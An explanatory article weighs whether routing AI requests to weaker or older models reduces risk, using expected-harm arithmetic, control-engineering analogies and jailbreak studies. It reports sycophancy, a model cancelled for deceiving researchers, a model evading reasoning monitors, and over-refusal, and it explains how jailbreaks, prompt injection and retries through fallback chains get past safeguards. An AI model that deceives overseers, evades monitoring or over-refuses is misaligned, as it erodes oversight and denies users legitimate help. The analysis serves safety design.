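# Whether falling back to a smaller or older AI model reduces risk

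## What falling back to a weaker model means

Companies that offer artificial intelligence to the public usually run several language models at once, which differ in price, speed and ability. A fallback happens when a service answers a request with a different model from the one that would normally answer it. The usual model is called the primary model, and its replacement is the fallback model. The fallback model is usually weaker, meaning that it scores lower on capability tests. Whether the switch is cautious depends a good deal on why the service made it and what it would have done otherwise, though developers and their customers tend to regard it as the cautious choice.

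### Four occasions for a fallback

The fallback most closely tied to safety happens when a classifier, a separate AI system that labels requests or answers, marks a request as possible misuse and the service passes it to another model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does this with its Fable line, its most capable models on general release. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a request to Claude Fable 5.2 for help building an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) may go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, while many requests about virology or drug design go to Claude Opus 5. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has similarly rerouted suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex,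 a programming model, to the "less cyber-capable" GPT-5.2, according to its *Cyber Safety*.

Fallback can also happen because servers fail or fill up. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, lets a user name up to three fallback models and tries them in order when the primary model is overloaded or unavailable. Anthropic's *Model configuration* distinguishes this from the switch for flagged content. After an overload, the tool tries the primary model again at the user's next message, whereas after a flag, the session stays on the fallback model until the user changes it back. Either switch can produce a handover, a change of models partway through a conversation or task with the earlier text carried over. Overloads happen whether or not a request is dangerous, so the requests that reach the weaker model during an outage are mostly ordinary ones.

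Cost is another reason to use a weaker model. A router picks one model for each request before any model answers, while a cascade tries the cheap model first and passes the request on if the answer looks unreliable. Microsoft offers a router that estimates how hard a prompt is, and its Cost mode sends most traffic to smaller, cheaper models. A router's choice is only loosely a fallback, since nobody chose the stronger model and then dropped it, but it raises the same question about risk because a weaker model answers where a stronger one could have. OpenAI described a rule for GPT-5 in 2025 that is closer to the usual meaning of fallback, in which a mini version of each model handled users' remaining queries once they reached their usage limits.

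Finally, a developer may withdraw a new model. Restoring the previous version is called a rollback. OpenAI rolled back an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger (OpenAI 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). Governments can also force a withdrawal. Anthropic cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a US export control directive, and customers received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8 (Willison 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). A developer can also stop a model before release, which leaves users with the older one. OpenAI reportedly did this with GPT-6.1 Astra after the model tried to deceive the company's researchers (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied,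 cheated, and accessed apps*).

Switching to a model chosen for how it handles certain topics is different from falling back to a weaker model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* covers complaints from paying users whose emotionally or legally sensitive conversations were switched to a more conservative model. OpenAI chose that model for the way it handles such topics. If the switch prevented harm, it did so because of the replacement's training, so the case is not evidence that weaker models are safer.

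### The failures at issue

Switching models can make one kind of failure rarer and another more common. Some failures, such as jailbreaks and prompt injections, require an attacker. In a jailbreak, a user words a prompt so that the model answers a request it was trained to refuse, for example by presenting a request for malware as part of a novel. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. For example, an assistant summarizing a web page might follow a hidden instruction to forward the user's email. Researchers usually measure both by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden output or action.

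Other failures happen without an attacker. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a citation to a court case that never took place. A model that doesn't know the answer can honestly say so, which is called abstention. Developers want a model to refuse some requests, such as one for instructions on making a nerve agent. Refusing a reasonable request, such as a parent's question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, is a mistake called over-refusal.

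Developers sometimes accept such mistakes on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Some of the traffic reaching the fallback model is therefore legitimate work, and for the people doing that work, the model's hallucination rate may well matter more than its resistance to jailbreaks.

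### Smaller, older and weaker

People often use "smaller", "older" and "weaker" interchangeably for fallback models. Size is roughly the number of adjustable values in a model, age is the time since its release, and weakness is lower performance on tests. The three often go together because developers have tended to make each generation larger and better than the last, but a fallback model need not be all three. GPT-5.6 Luna is weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol but belongs to the same generation. Claude Opus 4.8 is older than Opus 5 but belongs to the same product line. Developers seldom publish the sizes of their models, so product lines have to serve as a rough guide to size. Among Claude models, Haiku is the small line, Sonnet is the middle one and Opus is larger.

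How much weaker a model is also depends on the task. Fable 5.2 has one fallback model for cybersecurity and another for biology, because a model can be weak enough to be safe in one field but close enough to Fable 5.2 in the other to be a concern.

These distinctions matter most for safety training. Developers keep improving it, so a small new model can have better safety training than a large old one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in October 2025, is the clearest case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* reports that in automated tests it showed less misaligned behavior, such as deception or going along with misuse, than the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. It was also substantially better aligned than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. Sonnet 4.5 had come out only weeks earlier, so that comparison mostly reflects size, while the comparison between the two Haikus mostly reflects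 age. These results are somewhat reassuring for a service that falls back from Sonnet 4.5 to Haiku 4.5, but not for one that falls back to Haiku 3.5.

In the system card for Opus 5, the safety report that accompanies its release, Anthropic called it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit. Opus 5 scored better than Opus 4.8 and cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested. Yet flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 are sent to the older Opus 4.8. If the audit is right, the fallback model is somewhat more willing to help an attacker, though less able to.

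Newer models are not reliably safer either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnets, which were less capable. So evidence about a model's size can't replace evidence about its age, and neither is enough to determine how two particular models compare.

### Why a weaker model might be safer

The simplest argument for falling back to a weaker model is that it can do less damage. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it justified the new classifiers by the risk of uplift, meaning help toward a harmful goal beyond what a person could get without the model, for instance from a search engine. An attacker switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 should get less uplift.

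This argument holds only for tasks that the strong model can do and the weak one can't. In the dispute that led to Fable 5's suspension, researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards, got it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case obtained code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Opus 4.8 and others found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models in the exploit test, down to Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, since it wanted its model back on the market. But if the result is correct, sending this request to a weaker model would not have reduced the risk.

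A second argument is that people have had longer to find an older model's faults. The GPT-4o episode supports this. OpenAI's tests of the update before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the sycophancy was clear from real use. The version that OpenAI restored had already been in public use.

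Still, a model gains this advantage only with age, so a small model released last month doesn't have it. Attackers can also use that time to collect and share jailbreaks that work on the older model. And a good record under one kind of use may not carry over to another. This problem is known as distribution shift, which means that the requests a system now receives differ from those its developers tuned it on. A fallback model faces this problem when it suddenly takes over all of a stronger model's traffic, or when it receives mainly flagged requests.

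A weaker model should also be less able to deceive the people who test and supervise it. However, a more capable model can be less inclined to misbehave. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring of its written reasoning when told to, but was less likely overall than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions.

A weaker model can do less damage and is less able to deceive, and an older model has a longer track record. Being smaller does not by itself provide any of these advantages. All three apply when Opus 4.8 replaces Fable 5.2, but only the first two apply when GPT-5.6 Luna replaces Sol. None of these arguments is about how willing a model is to help with something harmful, and Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 are less willing than their predecessors.

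### What the fallback is compared with

People who say that falling back to a weaker model reduces risk often don't say what they are comparing it with. At least four alternatives are worth distinguishing.

A fallback model looks safest when compared with the primary model without safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 is close to that, since it is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic at first gave it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Opus 4.8 very probably poses less risk of cyberattacks than a Mythos 5 that anyone could use. But hardly anyone proposes making Mythos 5 available to everyone, so this comparison doesn't show much.

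A harder test compares the fallback with the primary model as protected by its refusal training, its classifiers, and any checks on who may use it. This comparison suits a router, since the stronger model would otherwise have answered under those protections. Here the newer model's better training counts against the fallback. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Android Authority, 2026) reports that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability, and that it resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Switching from Astra to Sol would therefore reduce what a successful attack yields but make an attack more likely to succeed, and which effect is larger has to be calculated. The comparison also applies to withdrawals. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions on the Sunday night to limit the sycophancy, so a patched version of the new model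 was already running when the company decided on a full rollback the next day.

The service could also refuse. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that developers who use Claude models through the company's API get a refusal for a flagged request unless they have set up a fallback. If misuse is the only concern, a fallback can't do better than a refusal the attacker can't get around, because an attacker gains at least as much from some answer as from none. (The attacker may take the request to another company's model, which makes the refusal less effective.) The fallback's advantage is that it reduces over-refusal. Anthropic defended it as "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable", which is a claim about usefulness. In the company's own test of the cybersecurity classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress on the attack tasks, but the model was set to block requests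 instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, so the test didn't measure the fallback. Anthropic prefers to refuse some requests. For example, a biology request that Opus 5's classifiers flag isn't passed to any other model.

The remaining alternative is to wait. OpenAI holds some flagged requests to its GPT-5.6 models for an additional automated check, and a user who doesn't want to wait may be able to retry on the weaker Luna. Claude users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. During an overload, users who wait are placed in a queue for the primary model. The delay is trivial for a student working on an essay but could be serious for an engineer trying to restore a hospital's computers. A pause also requires someone to be there to decide what to do next, so when Claude Code runs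 unattended with automatic switching off, a flagged request ends in a refusal.

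## Calculating when the substitution lowers expected harm

A weaker model may help attackers more often than a stronger one and yet give them worse help, so the effect of a fallback depends on the product of the two. The expected harm from one attempt at misuse is

P(model complies) × P(its help works) × severity

Here the second probability is the chance that an attacker who gets the help succeeds with it, and severity is the harm that one success does, in dollars, deaths or some other unit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common danger thresholds for AI companies based on a similar product, the number of attacks per year times the probability of success times the harm per success. For a fallback, the probability of success has to be split into the chance that the attacker gets help and the chance that the attacker then succeeds, because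 switching models can raise one and lower the other. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) measured the two parts separately, as the share of requests a model didn't refuse and the share it answered correctly.

### The same swap on a hard attack and an easy one

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the strong model complies with 5% of harmful requests and the weak one with 30%. For a hard task, such as breaking into a well-defended company network, the strong model's help works 60% of the time and the weak model's 5%. Out of 100 requests, the strong model yields 3 successful attacks (100 × 0.05 × 0.60) and the weak model 1.5 (100 × 0.30 × 0.05), so switching to the weak model halves the harm. For an easy task, such as writing a convincing scam email, the strong model's help works 90% of the time and the weak model's 80%. The strong model then yields 4.5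 successes and the weak model 24.

The weak model complies six times as often as the strong one, so the swap lowers harm only where the strong model's help works more than six times as often as the weak model's. It works 12 times as often for the hard attack and about 1.1 times as often for the easy one. If attackers attempt both attacks equally often, the swap prevents 1.5 hard successes for every 19.5 easy ones it adds, so it lowers total harm only if a hard success is more than 13 times as severe as an easy one.

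A gap as large as 60% against 5% is plausible for attacks with many steps, even if the models differ much less on each step. Anterola and colleagues multiply the success probabilities of the steps, because every step has to work. If the strong model gets each step right 95% of the time and the weak one 74%, a ten-step attack succeeds about 60% of the time with the strong model and 5% with the weak one. This assumes that one mistake ruins the attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which also estimates success step by step, warns that a model's errors take people time to fix and may go uncaught. But if the attacker catches every error and can retry each failed step once, the attack would succeed 98% of the time with the strong model and 50% with the weak one. The ratio falls from 12 to 2, and the swap now raises harm. A weaker model therefore protects best against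 attackers who can't tell when its help is wrong.

Repeatedly rewording a refused request has the opposite effect. Suppose each attacker tries 50 wordings and each wording has an independent chance of getting through. The strong model then complies at least once for 92% of attackers and the weak one for practically all of them. The strong model's better refusals now make little difference, and the weak model is slightly safer even for the easy harm, with 80 successes per 100 attackers against the strong model's 83. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the next. Anthropic also makes persistence more expensive by charging for some refusals, including those in biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests that it declines before any output.

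Some attackers would succeed without AI, so Anterola and colleagues subtract that baseline harm to get the uplift. If 70% of scammers would succeed at the easy harm unaided, the strong model's help adds 20 percentage points and the weak model's adds 10. Per 100 attempts, the strong model then causes 1 extra success and the weak one causes 3. Switching to the weak model still increases harm, but by 2 successes instead of 19.5. Leaving out the baseline exaggerates the danger of a compliant weak model most for harms that people can easily cause without it.

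### The cost to honest users

Most people who get the weaker model aren't attackers, and they can be harmed by its mistakes. The expected harm from an honest request is

P(error) × P(error goes unnoticed) × cost

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the strong model is wrong on 4% of honest requests and users miss half of its errors. The weak model is wrong on 12%, but users miss only 30% of its errors because they are cruder. The strong model then makes 2.0 unnoticed errors per 100 requests and the weak one 3.6. The share of errors that users miss matters because a model that errs more often can still do less damage if its errors are obvious enough.

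The balance between the two kinds of harm depends on what share of the rerouted requests are attacks. Consider an outage that sends a million requests to the weak model, of which one in a thousand is a hard attack. The swap prevents 15 successful attacks and adds about 16,000 unnoticed errors. It lowers total harm only if a successful attack does over a thousand times as much harm as an average unnoticed error, which is quite possible for a break-in but not for most misuse. Suppose instead that a classifier flags 1,000 requests, of which 100 are hard attacks. Sending all 1,000 to the weak model instead of letting the strong one answer prevents 1.5 successful attacks and adds about 14 errors, so a successful attack need only be about ten times as harmful as an error. Switching between the same two models can therefore lower total harm for flagged requests but raise it during an outage.

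### Retrying a refused request

A service can also keep the strong model and send the weak one only the requests that the strong one refuses. This gives an attacker a second chance. If the two models' decisions are independent, the service complies with 33.5% of harmful requests (1 − 0.95 × 0.70).

Assuming independence doesn't affect the result much. The share of requests complied with ranges from 30%, if the weak model complies with everything the strong one does, to 35%, if the two never comply with the same request. A service that lets the strong model's refusal stand complies with 5%. The table gives the results per 100 attempts, assuming independence.

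| Arrangement | Requests complied with | Successes, hard attack | Successes, easy harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model only, refusals stand | 5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Weak model only | 30 | 1.5 | 24 |
| Strong model first, refusals retried on the weak one | 33.5 | 4.4 | 27.3 |

Retrying is the worst of the three for both kinds of harm, because the attacker keeps every success from the strong model and gains some from the weak one. Adding the weak model as a second attempt raises the harm by almost half even for the hard attack, where using only the weak model would have halved it.

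Longer chains make this worse. Anthropic's API lets a developer name up to three fallback models and normally tries each in turn until one answers. With three fallback models that each comply 30% of the time, at least one of the four models would comply with 67% of harmful requests if they were independent. If they were not, the figure could be anywhere from 30% to 95%, depending on how much the requests they comply with overlap. Models from one developer probably refuse many of the same requests, which would put the true figure toward the lower end.

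Anthropic's fallback chain starts only when a safety classifier declines a request, so the choice is between retrying flagged requests and blocking them. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 flagged requests are attacks. Blocking all 1,000 prevents every attack but leaves the 900 honest requests unanswered. Retrying them on the weak model answers up to 900 honest requests and allows an average of 1.5 successful attacks if the attacks are hard, or 24 if they are easy. That is up to 600 honest answers per successful attack when attacks are hard and about 38 when they are easy. Whether retrying is worthwhile depends on the severity of the attack, but it is easier to defend when the weak model's help seldom leads to a successful attack.

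Anthropic's rules partly follow this reasoning. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5.5 fall back to Opus 5, which is less capable in that field. Attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning get no fallback. Flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and may block them again. These safeguards lower the probability that the fallback model complies, so they support retrying as much as the model's weakness does.

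The calculation also assumes that one model writes each answer. But when a classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, Anthropic's API passes the text written so far to the fallback model, which continues from there. The resulting help may then work more often than help from the weak model alone, because the strong model wrote part of it.

### Why averages over all traffic mislead

A company might compare two models by their average rate of harmful answers over all its traffic and conclude that the one with the lower rate is the safer fallback. That can be wrong when the service reroutes only some requests. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, a study of routers that choose models for safety, set out the correct relation:

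change in average harm = share of requests rerouted × (fallback model's mean harm on those requests − primary model's mean harm on those requests)

This holds exactly, because the same model answers every other request with or without the rerouting, so the expected harm from those requests cancels out. It also holds if each harmful answer counts in proportion to its severity.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests. The primary model would give 500 harmful answers if it handled all of them, and the fallback model would give 400. But the service reroutes only 2,000 requests, and on those the primary model would give 60 harmful answers (3%) and the fallback model 160 (8%). The fallback model's lower total comes entirely from the other 98,000 requests, which it never receives. Rerouting therefore raises the average rate of harmful answers by 0.02 × 5 percentage points, or 0.1 points, and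 the service gives 600 harmful answers instead of 500.

A serious increase in harm can also look trivial when a service reroutes only a small share of requests. In this example, the rate of harmful answers on rerouted requests more than doubled, but the average over all traffic rose only from 0.5% to 0.6%. If the service had rerouted one request in a thousand, the same 5-point difference would have raised the average by 0.005 points. Few monitoring systems would detect that, even though the rerouted requests could be the ones that matter most.

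Rerouted requests aren't always dangerous, though. After a fallback, Anthropic's API keeps sending the conversation to the fallback model for about an hour without trying the primary one, so many rerouted requests may be ordinary follow-up questions. Averages over all traffic are reliable only when the rerouted requests resemble the rest, as they roughly do in an outage.

### A backup that engineers can trust

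Control engineering has a rigorous version of the idea that a simpler backup makes a system safer. Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a simple, verified controller with a complex one that performs well but that nobody can fully verify. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the simple controller when the complex one's next command could lead to danger.

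*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the list first. A checker tests whether the result is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, a slow program that has been proven correct sorts the list instead. The user always gets a correctly sorted list, however bad the fast program is.

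Sha's example from aviation is closer to falling back to an older AI model. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated new controller and a backup based on control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Sha calls the old technology "simple, reliable and well understood". The new controller should also keep the plane in conditions that the old one can handle, because age alone doesn't make the backup safe.

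*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois slides based on Sha's, uses a formula to show why simplicity helps. The probability that a component runs for time t without failing is e^(−kCt/E), where C is its complexity, E is the development effort and k is a constant. A component that fails on average after 10 years has a 22% chance of lasting 15. Three such components that decide by majority vote have only a 13% chance, because at least two must still be working. If one such component has a backup a tenth as complex, and the two fail independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one still works after 15 years.

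Sha measures complexity by the number of states that someone would have to check, and a verified program has none left to check. By this measure, even a small language model is complex, because it has far too many states for anyone to check. Nobody has proved that one will refuse every dangerous request, and its developer can report only how often it refused such requests in tests. The 747's control laws also had a long record, but they did a narrow job that engineers understood.

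Simplex and model fallback also divide the work differently. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, limits Simplex to problems that split into a minimal set of functions, which the simple controller can guarantee, and a set of desirable extras. The simple controller performs worse than the main one but is better at staying safe, whereas the weak model in the worked example gives poorer answers and also refuses fewer harmful requests. Against misuse, a fixed refusal message is much closer to a Simplex backup, because anyone can verify that it contains no instructions for an attack.

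The switch must also come while recovery is still possible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't crashed, but no backup can stop it in time. The paper's main case is a system on the F-16 fighter that predicts when the plane is about to hit the ground, rolls it level and pulls it up. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a tight turn and gone into a dive. Switching too early is also a problem, since one pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

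Some fallbacks meet this condition because they happen before anything has gone wrong, as when a classifier flags a request before the primary model has written anything. If the classifier stops an answer halfway, the user may already have the dangerous part. An AI agent, a model that takes actions such as sending email or changing files, may have done something irreversible before the switch. A rollback comes after users have had the faulty model, for days in the case of GPT-4o. Recovery also depends on the particular backup. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) stresses that a safe switching rule can only be as good as engineers' description of the states from which the backup can recover. No one has an equivalent description for a language model that takes over a half-finished task.

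Sha also requires that faults in the complex component can't corrupt the simple one. A handover gives the fallback model the earlier conversation, including any hidden instructions that misled the primary model, so the same prompt injection may mislead the fallback model too. Sending the fallback model only the user's original request would reduce this problem, but it would lose the work done so far.

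A later version of Simplex drops the requirement that engineers verify the backup in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that a system stays safe even if both controllers are faulty, provided it starts with a safe plan and the decision module accepts a new plan only after checking that it is safe indefinitely. If a new plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed, which for a self-driving car might be to pull over and stop. This is more promising for language models, because safety depends on the checker rather than the weaker model. But the check needs an accurate model of the system. Engineers can predict where an aircraft will go, but a classifier that reads an answer can't predict what a person will do with it.

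*ADMITBench* (2026), a test of language models' advice for industrial plants, keeps Simplex's separation between an untrusted model and an independent checker but does not claim its formal safety guarantees. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, consider adapting such methods to language models an open question, because the models' failures come from unpredictable reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors.

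## Experiments on misuse of weaker and stronger models

Only testing can show how often a language model helps when it should refuse, and how useful that help is to an attacker. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether weaker models help more often in these cases. The results on usefulness are more consistent. Help from a weaker model is far less useful than help from a stronger one on some dangerous tasks, and about as useful on others.

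### Attacks on weaker and stronger targets

Before 2025 the evidence was thin and mixed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of the older studies. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) compared only three model sizes and found that people trying to provoke harmful answers generally had a harder time with the larger models. Anil and colleagues (2024) found that larger models are often easier to mislead with a long prompt full of examples of bad behavior.

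A much bigger experiment favored the stronger model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. The attackers were open models, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers first retrained 22 of them on about 1,500 harmful examples to stop them refusing to take part. Each attacker tried to get 50 kinds of harmful output from its target, with up to 25 attempts at each. The four attack methods imitate human testers, who use tricks such as role-play, emotional appeals and building up to a request over several messages. The 29 targets ranged from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, to OpenAI's o3. The researchers measured both sides' ability by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

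For most targets, the success rate of the best attack fell slowly as the target's exam score approached the attacker's, and quickly once the target was ahead. The typical relation was

ln(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

where s is the attack success rate. To find the gap, one converts each exam score p to ln(p / (1 − p)) and subtracts the target's figure from the attacker's. Panfilov and colleagues use this curve to forecast how people will fare against future models, assuming that a human attacker would score about 90% on the exam. On the curve, such a person would succeed 49% of the time against a model that scores 85%, and 82% of the time against a model that scores 70%. Falling back from the 85% model to the 70% one would therefore raise the success rate by two-thirds.

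The curve doesn't show that ability itself makes a model resistant, because other things tend to improve along with the exam score, including safety training. Three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, the four earliest Llama models in the experiment, resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Llama 2's training had made it too quick to refuse, since it sometimes rejected harmless requests, and that Llama 3 8B had been trained against similar attacks. Later Llama models followed the usual trend. So an old, weak model can be hard to jailbreak, but a company using one as a fallback should check whether it also refuses harmless requests.

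### Smaller and larger models from the same family

A company usually falls back to another of its own models, so comparisons within a model family are more useful than comparisons across the whole market. Two studies of small open models allow comparisons within a family.

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 63 models from 15 families, with between 100 million and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a model). The researchers put 70 forbidden questions to each model, both directly and using seven jailbreaks. The average success rate was above 40% for 30 models, and 24 models answered more than half of the questions when asked directly. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because the questions include some on topics such as political lobbying and government decisions, which nearly every model answered.

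In *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 13 small models and three larger ones, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on five sets of harmful questions and five kinds of jailbreak. They conclude that models become less secure as they get smaller. On average, the jailbreaks succeeded 31% of the time against the small models and 25% of the time against the larger ones. But all three larger models are Llama models or derive from one, so the difference may be due as much to the developer as to size.

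Within a model family, the larger model was often easier to attack. The table gives average success rates. The averages from Wang and colleagues include plain requests, while those from Yi and colleagues cover only jailbreaks.

| Model | Wang and colleagues | Yi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 31% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 36% | 34% |
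| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 29% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 32% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 39% | – |
| SmolLM, 135 million | 40% | – |
| SmolLM, 360 million | 60% | – |
| SmolLM, 1.7 billion | 67% | – |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 35% | – |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 27% | – |

Of these four families, only Google's Gemma was harder to attack in larger sizes. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models follow instructions better, including those in a jailbreak.

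Some small models also resisted attacks only because they didn't understand them. Yi and colleagues found that TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 64% of plain requests but to only 9% of requests that hid a key word in a picture made of typed characters. It mostly replied to the disguised requests with meaningless text, which the grader counted as harmless. An attacker could ask the question directly instead, so the 9% rate is weak evidence that TinyLlama is safe.

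The order of the Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, reversed when the requests were plain. When Yi and colleagues asked harmful questions directly, the smallest model answered 8% of them and the 3-billion-parameter model answered fewer than 1%. Howe and colleagues used a different grader and saw a similar pattern, with the smallest model refusing 56% of plain harmful requests and the 14-billion-parameter model refusing 98%. Larger Qwen2.5 models are therefore better at refusing plain requests, but they may be easier to trick.

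Larger models did badly here, although stronger models did well in the 600 pairings. This may be because even the larger models here are small and much weaker than the people who write jailbreaks. The curve from Panfilov and colleagues is nearly flat in that range, so differences in training can easily outweigh differences in ability. A fallback between two of a company's best models is more likely to be on the steep part of the curve, where a loss of ability matters more.

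### Separating size, age and safety training

Howe and colleagues isolated the effect of size by testing models that had no safety training. They trained ten models of the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, on simple classification tasks such as recognizing spam. They then added text to each item to try to make the model change its answer. They counted only the items that a model had classified correctly beforehand, so that its ordinary mistakes wouldn't count as successful attacks.

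Larger size alone made models more resistant to the attack on some tasks but not on others. When models judged whether a movie review was positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one less than a fiftieth of its size. Size made no clear difference when models compared the lengths of two words.

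Larger models needed fewer examples than smaller ones to reach the same resistance through adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks until it resists them. They were also often better at resisting kinds of attack they hadn't trained on. But each example takes more computing on a larger model, so smaller models gained more from the same amount of computing. At every size, doubling both the attacker's and the defender's computing favored the attacker, although this advantage shrank as the models grew.

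These results may not carry over to chatbots, because misclassifying a spam email is very different from explaining how to make a weapon. If they do, safety training helps a large model more than a small one, but a large model's size doesn't protect it if the developer did too little of that training.

Age is easier to isolate, because some developers release a model of the same size in each generation. Alibaba released four Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters between September 2023 and September 2024. Wang and colleagues found average attack success rates of 31%, 42%, 32% and 39%, in order of release. They link the rise in the second generation to the addition of more languages. The second generation of SmolLM models was harder to attack than the first at all three sizes, and the rate for the largest fell from 67% to 52%. A newer model can therefore be safer than an older one of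 the same size, but it isn't always.

Training changed the results considerably even when size and age were nearly the same. MiniCPM-2B, a small Chinese model, has two versions that differ in their final training. Attacks succeeded 29% of the time on the version trained on example answers, and 54% of the time on the version also trained on pairs of better and worse answers. According to Wang and colleagues, models with this extra training often first refused a harmful request and then complied.

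Distillation, training one model on the answers of another, can do even more damage. The Chinese company DeepSeek retrained Llama 3 8B on reasoning written by its own much larger model, R1. In Yi and colleagues' tests, the original Llama model gave harmful answers to 6% of plain requests and the retrained version to 47%. This matters for fallbacks because developers often use distillation to make small models. Yi and colleagues warn that if the training material contains little about safety, a small model may learn to reason like its teacher but not to refuse harmful requests as its teacher does.

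Developers can also shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely, a method called quantization. Yi and colleagues tested three quantized versions of a Qwen2.5 model and found that quantization didn't clearly make the model easier to jailbreak. A fallback that is a compressed copy of the primary model may therefore keep most of that model's safety training, although this evidence comes from a single small model.

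### Misuse tests on Claude models

The small open models are much weaker than the fallback models that large AI companies use. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 compares stronger models. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without the extra safeguards that protect Fable 5, and compared it with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic offered only to selected partners.

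The broadest test was an automated audit, with about 2,900 sessions for each model. In each session, an AI investigator tried to provoke bad behavior in an invented situation by playing the user and making up tool results, and it could go back and try again. Another model scored the behavior, including any cooperation with fraud, cyberattacks or weapons development. Mythos 5 was about as open to misuse as the older Opus 4.8, and both were much less open to it than Sonnet 4.6, an older mid-tier Claude model.

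The one exception was when the investigator planted harmful replies earlier in the conversation, as if the model had written them. In those cases, Mythos 5 was about as likely as Sonnet 4.6 to continue in the same way, and more likely than Opus 4.8.

Anthropic ran this audit on its own models and used its own models as investigators and judge, which could have biased the scores. The nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute ran a smaller audit with judges from three companies. In that audit, Mythos 5 also scored roughly the same as other recent Claude models on most measures.

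Anthropic's simpler tests show how much the ranking depends on the kind of request. The coding column covers requests such as writing malware, and the computer column covers tasks such as collecting data on people without permission.

| Model | Harmful answers to plain harmful requests | Refusals of malicious coding requests | Refusals of malicious computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 2.9% | 90% | 86% |
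| Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 95% | 94% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.5% | 95% | 82% |
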